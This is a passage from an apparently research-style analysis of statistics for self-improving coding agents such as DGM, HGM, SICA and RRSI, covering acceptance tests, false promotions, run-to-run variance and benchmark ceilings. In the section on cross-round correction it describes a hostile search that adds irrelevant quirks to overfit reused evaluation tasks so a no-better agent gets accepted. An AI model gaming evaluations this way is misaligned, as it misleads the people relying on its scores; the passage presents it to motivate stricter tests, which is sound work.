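$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2}{\delta_{t,p}}.$$

With d = 0.2, a typical value for coding agents, α = 0.05, and one candidate per round, L is 5.1 in the first round. By round 40, after five acceptances, there are 575,757 possible histories, δ has fallen to about one in 800 billion, and L has risen to 28.1.

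| Evaluation tasks | First round | Round 40, after five acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 points | 43 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 24 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 15 points |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 7.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |

One agent cannot lead another by more than the share of tasks on which they disagree, which is 20 points here. The entries of 43 and 24 points exceed that limit, so REUSE would practically never accept another change.

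The formula is an approximation for large samples, but the exact sign test gives similar results. With 100 disagreements in 500 tasks, a candidate in round 40 has to win 85 of them, a lead of 14 points. In the first round it has to win 63, a lead of 5.2 points, and a candidate whose true improvement is 6.4 points passes about three-quarters of the time.

REUSE would work better on a coding benchmark if the search used the evaluation set only a few times. If the first three submissions all succeeded, the fourth would have to improve the score by about 9 points on 500 tasks, instead of 15. REUSE could then accept a gain as large as DGM's 30 points in three steps of 10, if d stayed near 0.2. At DGM's prices, testing the starting agent and four candidates on 500 tasks would cost about $14,600, or two-thirds of the cost of its whole search run. DGM's diagnosis step would also need a separate supply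 of tasks, because REUSE gives the search no logs or tests from the evaluation set.

### Is a correction across rounds necessary?

ZayxShawn argues that a correction designed to limit false promotions across rounds does harm. In the planted-improvement experiment, the correction missed the improvement completely when α was 0.01. With only 20 tasks, it recovered 41 points, while PACE recovered about 58.

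Sun and colleagues object that PACE's guarantee assumes the search did not use the evaluation tasks to design the candidate, which is false once earlier results on those tasks have guided the search. They also show how a hostile search could exploit a rule that does not get stricter. The search makes a series of small real improvements and adds an irrelevant quirk to each. Each acceptance reveals a quirk that happens to suit the evaluation tasks. After enough acceptances, the search submits a candidate whose only change is to add all the successful quirks again. This candidate is no better than the incumbent but scores higher on the reused tasks. They prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, such a search almost certainly succeeds if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of acceptances.

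An ordinary search has no such plan, and the measured difference was much smaller. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, testing each candidate at the 5% level led to four false promotions in 30 search runs with 2,000 examples and three with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, its final score was also about the same as REUSE's, at 7.23 points against 7.19.

Wu and colleagues compared search runs with and without the correction in four simulated settings. When each test had its own 5% risk, between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs made at least one false promotion. Sharing one risk budget across tests reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect, because harmful promotions were extremely rare under both rules. The shared budget led to lower final performance and needed more testing in all four settings, because it made weak improvements harder to detect.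 For example, a test that would detect a certain weak improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only 4.6% of the time at the level left for the tenth candidate.

On small benchmarks the choice matters less than the guarantees suggest, because PACE is already much stricter than 5%. Twelve disagreements give a useless candidate few chances to reach E = 20. For 60 tasks with exactly 12 disagreements, the probability of acceptance is:

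| True change | Usual rule | PACE | REUSE, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 21% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 points | 39% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| +3 points | 60% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| +10 points | 95% | 21% | 16% |

With 80 useless candidates, PACE would make about 0.6 false promotions, compared with 31 under the usual rule. But it would also reject nearly all 3-point improvements and four out of five 10-point ones. Sixty tasks are too few for either method to detect improvements of the size most edits bring.

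Developers who only want a good final agent can reasonably skip a statistical correction across rounds, since changes with no effect do little damage. Forecasters have more reason to use one, because they may need to know whether the agent was still improving near the end of the search, and a single false promotion there can make it look as if it was.

Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. In their experiments, an average of 2.8% of the changes it accepted were false, and its average gain of 24.8 points was the highest of the rules they compared. In the same experiments, one version of SGM accepted no changes and another accepted three in total. But TRUST's formal guarantee is weak. With the settings used, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower performance by 10 points or more.

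A larger benchmark makes strict rules more practical, especially if the program can stop a test early. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 tasks per round. Its method, BranchCert, looks for a candidate that gains at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics tasks and loses no more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge tasks. It runs the tasks in random order until the answer is clear, and all rounds share one 5% error budget. In six recorded search runs in which the model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own prompt, BranchCert needed 19.4% of the possible task results and made no wrong decisions.

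The same paper compares BranchCert with a common shortcut, which accepts a candidate after testing it on three mathematics tasks and a small set of control tasks. In three new search runs with equal budgets, the shortcut accepted 22 changes, 18 of which did not meet the requirement, and the agents finished 0.8 points below their starting score on held-out mathematics tasks. BranchCert accepted three changes, all of which met the requirement, and its agents gained 11.2 points. BranchCert's guarantee covers only the benchmark's tasks, so improvement on other tasks still needs separate evidence.

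### Archives that keep weak versions on purpose

One could argue that none of this applies to archive-based systems. DGM, for example, has no incumbent to replace, and a strict acceptance rule would remove many of the weak agents it keeps as possible ancestors of strong ones.

A mediocre agent in the archive does little harm, since the search can always go back to a better one. This is a good argument against testing agents before they enter. But DGM still uses noisy scores to choose parents, to decide which agents get more testing and to name the best agent at the end. Whenever a lucky score makes an agent the new "best", the best-so-far curve records a false promotion, even though DGM has not discarded anything.

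Sun and colleagues' DGM-style search kept an archive and chose parents by a formula like DGM's, but 17.6% of the changes to its best agent were false. It gained only 3.89 points, compared with 7.04 for the simplest rule, which accepted changes in the same way but always edited the current best agent. The smaller gain is weak evidence about DGM itself, because the experiment adjusted the settings of a simple classifier, at most two at a time. There is less need to pass through weak versions when adjusting settings this way than when rewriting an agent's code.

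The two approaches are compatible. SGM already proposes changes and confirms them in separate steps, and it works with any method of generating candidates. A run could add weak agents to its archive freely and apply a strict test only when an agent is about to become the new best. The curve would then rise only at confirmed improvements, and the search could still explore from any agent in the archive.

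## What can one to three runs say about a method?

Repeating a search run from the same starting agent could produce a quite different final agent, even with strict acceptance tests. One run is still enough to show that a particular final agent is better than its starting agent, if researchers then test both on enough new tasks. But researchers need several runs to show that a method finds better agents, or finds better ones than a rival method, because each run counts as a single observation no matter how many tasks its final agent attempts.

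In their paper on HGM, Wang and colleagues define the goal of a search method π in a way that makes the difference clear:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a_{\text{final}})\,\right].$$

U is an agent's true performance, and the expectation is an average over all the final agents the method might have produced from the same start. One search run yields one of those agents.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the final agents' true performance across search runs, and let σ be the standard error of one evaluation pass. If researchers run the search R times and give each final agent m fresh passes, the average result has a standard error of

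$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{R}}.$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between search runs (τ) and 2.4 points between evaluation passes on the same agent (σ), the typical figure for 200 tasks. One search run with one pass gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Ten passes on the same final agent lower it only to 3.1, whereas three search runs with one pass each lower it to 2.2.

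### How one early edit shapes a search

Each agent in a search is built on an earlier one, so a chance event near the start can affect everything that follows (path dependence). In DGM's SWE-bench search, Zhang and colleagues identify agent 24 as a key innovation from which many later agents descend. They also note that two attempts to build the same feature, such as a more precise editing tool, can perform very differently.

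An agent's score only weakly predicts how well its branch will do. In the DGM and SICA searches, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.44 between agents' own scores and the best score among their descendants. Noise in the scores partly explains why the correlation is weak.

A simple model shows how much path dependence can add to search variance. Suppose one edit is worth 10 points and half of all search runs find it. This edit alone then gives the final agents' performance a standard deviation of 5 points. Three search runs would all find the edit or all miss it a quarter of the time, and would then show none of this variation.

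*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, although the agents were improving scientific machine-learning models, not their own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of six problems four times. On PFDelta, a large gain depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of the four attempts. On Mars-Bench, most of the gain came from switching to a stronger base model, and the gain appeared in every attempt. If self-improvement runs behave similarly, gains from obvious fixes should repeat more reliably than gains from rare ideas.

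Repeated runs show how much a result varies by chance only if each run redraws everything that chance could have changed. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search on 120 tasks that starts from a set of model-generated samples. The number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 across four repeats with the same stored samples and 2.24 across three new sets of samples, so reusing the stored samples had hidden most of the variation.

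### DGM's three Polyglot searches

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM three times on Polyglot to check its stability. The final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which they take as evidence that the results are consistent and reproducible. Each score is out of 50 tasks, so the only three scores that fit these figures are 38%, 42% and 42% (19, 21 and 21 tasks solved). The headline score of 38.0% was therefore probably the lowest of the three, which is evidence against their having published only their luckiest run.

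Three results still leave wide margins. If final scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the mean is

$$40.7\pm4.30\times\frac{2.3}{\sqrt3},$$

or about 35% to 46%. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself an estimate from three numbers. Even the bottom of this interval is far above the starting score of 14%, so the repeats are good evidence that DGM reliably raises its score on these 50 tasks.

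Three runs give a poor estimate of how much results vary. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 1.2 to 14.5 points. One search would be nearly as good as many at the low end, but at the high end two searches with identical settings could easily finish 20 points apart.

The scores are also the best of many, and best scores vary less than single ones because the best of 40 is low only if all 40 are low. For 40 equally good agents, the standard deviation of the top score is about 0.48 times that of a single score. On 50 tasks, where the noise in a single score is typically 4.7 points, that is 2.2 points, almost exactly the spread that Zhang and colleagues observed. If only ten agents reached the 50-task test, the standard deviation would be 2.8 points.

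The winners' true abilities can vary more than their scores do. Suppose the agents within each search differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the same as the noise. Across repeated searches, the top scores would then have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, while the true abilities of the agents that earned them would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Fresh tests of all three final agents would have measured the differences in ability directly, but Zhang and colleagues give a full-benchmark score, 30.7%, for only one best agent.

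### Five searches per method

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times, including their new system, DGM-H, and several versions of DGM. They report the median of the five results with a 95% bootstrap interval. They draw five results at random from the original five, allowing repeats, take the median, and do this 1,000 times. With only five results, the lowest is the median in nearly 6% of such draws, and the same is true of the highest. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of the medians at each end, so it runs from the worst result to the best.

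On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the five DGM-H results ranged from 30% to 38%, with a median of 34%. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. On the full benchmark, the five final agents scored between 23.1% and 28.0%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Evaluation noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points on 225 tasks, so the final agents may have been almost equally good.

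Zhang and colleagues call DGM-H's gains comparable to DGM's, based on DGM's single headline search. But on the 50 tasks, all three of DGM's repeated searches scored at least as high as the best of the five DGM-H searches, so DGM may be somewhat better on this benchmark.

Search variance was much larger on a task in which agents predict whether a conference accepted a research paper. The original DGM's median test score over five searches was 0%, so at least three searches scored zero, but the best found an agent that got 51% of the decisions right. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and no search could make progress until an edit fixed that. A single run of DGM on this task could therefore have shown either no improvement or a large one.

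Five searches were enough to separate methods that differed greatly. On paper review, DGM-H's worst search scored 59% and DGM's best scored 51%. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all five results of one would beat all five of the other is less than 1%. (The Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, so their reported values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or a different pairing.)

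Five searches were too few to establish a smaller difference. DGM-H had a median of 71%, compared with 59% for a version of DGM that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand. The ranges overlapped, and the 12-point difference was not statistically significant.

### DGM and its weaker versions

To find out which parts of DGM matter, Zhang and colleagues compared it with three weaker versions. In the first, the starting agent writes every edit, so improved agents never make edits. The second always edits the agent with the highest score. The third has no archive and always edits the latest agent that still works.

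The only repeats the paper mentions are DGM's three Polyglot searches. It describes each SWE-bench experiment as a single run, so each SWE-bench score in the table appears to come from one search. The last column gives the result of testing each weaker version's single Polyglot score against DGM's three, assuming that the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Two-sided p-value on Polyglot |
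|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | – |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 0.04 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | 0.06 |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 0.01 |

The Polyglot evidence for the full system is moderately strong, but the p-values may be too low because the weaker versions could vary more between searches than DGM does. Without an archive, one bad edit can spoil every later agent, so path dependence should be strongest in that version. *Hyperagents* supports this with experiments in which DGM-H without an archive had a median score of 0% on paper review, but at least one of its five searches reached 56%.

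On SWE-bench, the full system leads the version with a fixed editor by 11 points. That is about three standard errors if the only source of error is luck in single attempts at 200 tasks, so the two final agents probably differ on those tasks. Whether the lead is also evidence that the two methods differ depends on how much final scores vary between searches, which nobody has measured on SWE-bench. If their standard deviation is 2.3 points, as on Polyglot, the standard error of the difference between two single searches is 3.3 points, and a lead of 11 is convincing. If the standard deviation is 7 points, the standard error is about 10, and the lead is weak evidence.

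The SWE-bench scores may not come from the same tasks. DGM's 50.0% comes from 200 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 200, or out of 60, gives 39.7%. That score would fit 23 successes on 58 tasks, perhaps because two of the 60 produced no result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that open-ended exploration is essential. Their case is strongest for keeping an archive, because the version without one made almost no progress on either benchmark. Their case for choosing parents partly at random, instead of always editing the best agent, is weaker. In the 30-run classifier experiment by Sun and colleagues, always editing the current best worked better than a DGM-style choice of parent.

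### HGM, DGM and SICA on equal budgets

Wang and colleagues gave HGM, DGM and SICA the same starting agent and models, and a budget of 800 attempts at individual tasks. Their percentages look more precise than they are, since the Polyglot figures all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 59. These tasks come from DGM's 10-task and 50-task lists, which share one exercise.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Solved | Polyglot | Solved, if 59 tasks |
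|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 | 20.3% | 12 |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | 25.4% | 15 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 32 | 27.1% | 16 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 34 | 30.5% | 18 |

HGM solved two more tasks than DGM on each benchmark, a combined lead of four. Repeated passes on SWE-bench suggest that two equally good agents disagree on 22% of tasks. At that rate, the difference between their totals on 119 tasks has a standard error of about five tasks, so HGM's lead is less than one standard error, even before allowing for search variance. The three systems rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but this would happen by chance one time in six if they were equally good.

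SICA's SWE-bench result of 50.0% comes from an incomplete search. After 360 of its 800 attempts, SICA repeatedly ran into errors because its inputs had become too long for the model. This is a real weakness, but one search is not enough to tell how often it occurs. The result is also weak evidence of what SICA would have achieved with all 800 attempts.

The 2025 preprint by Wang and colleagues and the final version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, give the same scores for this comparison. Neither version reports repeated searches or error bars. The final version adds a score on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. This score is further evidence about the agent HGM found, but it does not show that HGM would find an equally good one again.

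Comparing each method's best score can also mislead, because the winner's curse can inflate one method's score more than another's. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares several methods for designing scaffolds. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten more times, the validation scores fell for every automated search method. The bias may have worked against HGM in its comparison with DGM and SICA, because Wang and colleagues chose DGM's and SICA's final agents by raw average but chose HGM's with a more cautious rule that penalises agents with few tests.

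The claim that HGM is faster has better support. HGM used 517 allocated CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with DGM's 2,385. Each figure also comes from a single search, but the differences are large and have a plausible cause. HGM starts a new edit or test as soon as a processor is free, whereas DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks.

### What a second search adds

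Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, repeated every search in their main experiment once. RRSI is a method for improving scaffolds that limits how many edits a candidate can combine and gives no automatic credit for gains within the measured noise. Each repeat kept the starting scaffold, the model, the search tasks and the budget, and redrew only the randomness in the proposed edits. The model was Claude Opus 4.8. Scores are in percent:

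| Benchmark | Role | Starting scaffold | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | search set | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | other benchmark | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Harvey LAB, 120 tasks | search set | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Harvey LAB, 40 tasks | held-out tasks | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench | other benchmark | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval | other benchmark | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
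| APEX-Agents | other benchmark | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| EngDesign | search set | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Frontier-Eng | other benchmark | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Both searches improved every score, and their results differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 points elsewhere. The nine rows come from three pairs of searches, one each for coding, office work and engineering design, so they are not nine independent repeats. A lucky pair of office-work searches, for example, would affect five rows.

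A second search is a good check against a fluke. If a method improves an agent in only one search out of ten, two searches in a row would both succeed 1% of the time. With no failures, one success rules out success rates below 5% at the 95% confidence level, two successes rule out rates below 22%, and three rule out rates below 37%.

Two searches give almost no information about how much results vary between searches. A difference of 1.8 points gives an estimated standard deviation of 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 41. The close agreement on APEX-Agents may also be partly luck. The two searches' agents differed by 0.3 points, while two single passes by an unchanged agent over the benchmark's 480 tasks would typically differ by about 2. Agreement this close would be more likely if each agent's score were averaged over several passes.

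Xia and colleagues also compared RRSI with four other methods on the office-work tasks, but they show no repeat searches for those methods. RRSI's two searches averaged 43.6% and 43.7% on the three other benchmarks, while Meta-Harness, the best of the other methods, averaged 40.6%. One unlucky Meta-Harness search could in principle explain the 3-point gap.

The rest of the experiment makes that less likely. The four rivals and an unrestricted version of RRSI started from the same scaffold and finished between 38.0% and 40.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. That spread includes real differences between methods as well as luck, so it is a rough substitute for the missing repeats. RRSI's scores are about four standard deviations above the group's average. So its advantage over scaffold searches of this general kind is probably real, but the experiment is not enough to rank the rivals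 against each other.

### How many searches would settle a 5-point difference?

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, went through a similar debate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that many published comparisons relied on only a few training runs per task, and that conclusions could change with many more runs. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages.

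For two search methods, the number of runs needed depends on s, the standard deviation of the final score between searches, including any noise in the final test. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each method needs about

$$R\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\Delta^2}+1$$

search runs. The added 1 allows for having to estimate s from the same few results. The formula has a factor of 2 because both methods' averages contain error, and separate searches have no natural pairing that would cancel part of it.

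Zeng and colleagues found that the middle half of reported margins ranges from 1.2 to 6.6 points. The table uses those two values along with a difference of 5 points:

| Standard deviation between searches | Basis | Δ = 1.2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | DGM's three Polyglot searches | 59 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.4 points | DGM-H's five Polyglot searches | 127 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 points | a 10-point edit that half of searches find | 274 | 17 | 10 |

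Five to 17 searches per method is a reasonable range for detecting a 5-point difference. If the standard deviation were 14.5 points, the upper limit for DGM, 133 searches per method would be needed. With one search per method, the true difference would have to be about 9 points for 80% power even if the standard deviation were only 2.3 points, and researchers would have to know the standard deviation from another source.

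A DGM search on SWE-bench costs about $22,000, so nine searches for each of two methods would cost nearly $400,000 at that price. Cheaper models and benchmarks make repeats more realistic. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all their experiments with three methods, so repeating everything nine times would cost about $45,000. But Zeng and colleagues ran their most expensive settings on only some of their models. A single scaffold search on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens, and testing each resulting scaffold took another 424 attempts, eight on each of 53 tasks.

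## When has the benchmark run out, and not the agent?

Repeated searches can all level off at the same score even though the agents are still getting better. Every benchmark has a ceiling, and near it a better agent gains few points or none. Some tasks may be broken because the environment no longer works or the tests check for something the description doesn't mention. Other tasks may be sound but too hard for the fixed language model with any scaffold. Scores also have little room to rise near 100%, since an agent that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points.

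A benchmark's ceiling can be far below 100%. One benchmark in SICA's main experiment asked the agent to find where a piece of code was defined. The score started at 35%, peaked at 43% and ended at 40% after 15 iterations. Robeyns and colleagues blame the low scores on poor data, because some definitions were in libraries missing from the environment.

### Equal steps that look like slowing

The log-odds scale corrects for the compression near 100%. An agent's odds are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

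$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A score of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, 50% to even odds, 80% to 4 to 1, and 94% to about 16 to 1. Each step multiplies the odds by about four, but the steps are 30, 30 and 14 percentage points. If an agent took the same time over each step, its progress would seem to slow down on a percentage plot but would follow a nearly straight line on a log-odds plot.

The scale also changes how gains from different starting points compare:

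| Search run | Scores | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% | 30.0 | 1.39 |
| HGM on SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% to 61.4% | 8.2 | 0.34 |
| RRSI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, first search | 74.2% to 80.2% | 6.0 | 0.34 |

Percentage scores are compressed near 0% and 100%, and after allowing for this, RRSI's 6-point gain is as large as HGM's 8.2-point gain. DGM finished at 50%, where the compression is weakest, so compression cannot explain any slowing late in its search.

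The log-odds scale comes from the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. The model gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty z, and sets the log-odds of success to θ − z. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page fits this model to the results of 134 agents on all 500 tasks. For results left out of the fit, the model predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. This supports describing an agent by a single ability, but it does not show that equal steps in log-odds are equally hard to achieve.

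Log-odds also magnify noise near the top. With 200 randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.30 at 94%. If broken tasks cap the score at c, the denominator of the odds should be c − p instead of 1 − p. A rise from 80% to 85% is a step of 0.35 if the ceiling is 100%, but 0.75 if it is 90%. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of the ceiling before relying on log-odds for high scores.

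### How broken is SWE-bench Verified?

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 problems that none of the five best public submissions had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14 invalid. Extrapolating from this, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling on scores at 90% to 95%.

A larger audit, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found more faults. It covered 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a problem from the code checker Pylint import a function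 called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so an agent can fix the bug and still fail.

If no agent could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best scores seemed to be levelling off just below that, having risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. But as of September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, in a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. That agent failed 15 problems, so unless the tests had changed in the meantime, it solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

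Newer models may be better at guessing what a test requires, but they may also remember it from training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, from Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced it. The highest score a model can reach therefore depends on its training data as well as on the tests.

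Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review agents' solutions that had passed the automatic grading. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Maintainers may reject code for reasons other than correctness, but a score near 100% does not mean that nearly all the solutions are good enough to use.

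Laboratories disagree about whether to keep using the benchmark. OpenAI has stopped, while Anthropic still reported scores on it in June 2026. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's scores as 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it considers it saturated, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

### Terminal-Bench before and after repair

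Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, according to its release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Other tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. One required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different database system.

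Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page compares 14 combinations of model and scaffold on the old and repaired versions of the benchmark. Twelve scored higher on the repaired version, and the other two fell by less than a point. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 in the scaffold Claude Code, from 58.0% to 70.1%. A search run on the old version could have made many edits to address failures that the benchmark caused. Comparisons between agents were less affected. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

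They also found that switching the same OpenAI model from the scaffold Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. The model could solve those tasks but ran out of time in the slower scaffold, which is easy to mistake for a limit of the model.

After the repairs, each task has been solved by at least one agent, so 100% is possible in principle. The best scores are within one point of each other: 87.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra on Snorkel AI's list, and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, a figure from Anthropic reported by R&D World. Such close scores could mean that agents have reached a ceiling in practice, but the slow progress on SWE-bench Verified near 81% also looked like a ceiling and turned out not to be one.

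### When the model may be the limit

Robeyns and colleagues ran a second SICA search on two reasoning benchmarks, AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for school students) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The agent could pass questions to a sub-agent that used the reasoning model o3-mini. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini alone scored 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The search added components such as a symbolic calculator and an independent checker for mathematics, but performance improved little. The whole agent averaged 76% over the two benchmarks.

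The flat curve is at least partly a failure of the search, although Robeyns and colleagues call it saturation, since a scaffold has little to add when the model already does well. The 76% score is below the model's own average of 83%. If the conditions were comparable, a scaffold that simply passed every question to the model and returned its answer would have gained about 7 points, and the search did not find it. In many attempts the main agent did little more than delegate the problem. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added components for step-by-step reasoning interrupted the reasoning that o3-mini had learned in training.

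Comparing the final agent with other scaffolds around the same model gives a better idea of the model's limit. HGM's best agent scored 61.4% with GPT-5-mini, and Vals AI measured 60.8% for that model in its minimal scaffold. The two scaffolds are very different but scored nearly the same, as we would expect if the model were the limit. By contrast, RRSI's two coding agents scored 83.4% and 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8, while Vals AI measured 88.6% for the same model in the minimal scaffold. Reasoning settings and token limits may differ, but a ceiling in the tasks or the model probably doesn't explain RRSI's small gain on that benchmark.

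### Larger gains in games

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose scaffold search gained nothing on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, suspected that the benchmark left too little room. They turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each level's score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human:

$$\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right).$$

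An agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets only a quarter of the credit for the level. In the experiment, the agent had 2,000 actions per game and could revise its scaffold while playing. These are the average scores over the 25 public games:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory files | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory files, tools and other parts of the scaffold | 77.5 | 38.2 |

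Both models gained about 80%, but part of that came from playing more efficiently. The average number of levels completed, out of 7.3, rose by less than 40%, from 4.5 to 6.2 with Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

The paper mentions no repeats of this experiment. But the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game, so the 25 games are somewhat like 25 small searches. The average gain has a standard error of about 7 points for Opus and 5 for GPT-5.6 Terra, estimated from how much the gain varied between games. The average gains of 34 and 17 points are therefore unlikely to be luck.

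The game tr87 shows how easy it is to conclude wrongly that a task is beyond a model. GPT-5.6 Terra misread the game's small symbols. When it could change only its memory files, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it used a tool it wrote to read the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions.

The results are weaker on EdgeBench, where the agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays a game, such as NetHack or a theme-park simulation. Revising the scaffold raised the best score, averaged over five games and two runs, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. It helped in seven of the ten combinations of game and model. The average gains are about 2.0 and 1.4 standard errors, based on the variation between games, which is not much evidence with only five games.

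The ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the Terminal-Bench experiment in more than headroom. The Terminal-Bench search had to find one scaffold for all tasks, while each game scaffold had to work only in the game where the agent wrote it and was not tested in others. The paper also includes a version of the Terminal-Bench experiment that revised the scaffold separately for each task. Without unit tests, this version scored 71.8%, compared with 69.3% for repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold. With unit tests, it scored 75.5%, compared with 76.9%. So adapting the scaffold to each task is not enough to produce gains like those in ARC-AGI-3.

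The games also gave the agent detailed scores as it played, whereas a Terminal-Bench task only passes or fails. The games last longer too, so the agent can benefit from the same tool many times. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times. Most of the models were newer, and the searches started from well-developed scaffolds instead of a single shell tool. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared scaffold revision in the games only with repeated refinement, not with the independent attempts that did so well on Terminal-Bench. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

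Agents also had more room to improve on Terminal-Bench than their scores suggest. In a test with a larger budget, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, but 88.7% in at least one of ten independent attempts. A scaffold that made the model reliably solve the tasks it sometimes solved would have raised its score by about 20 points.

### How to estimate a ceiling

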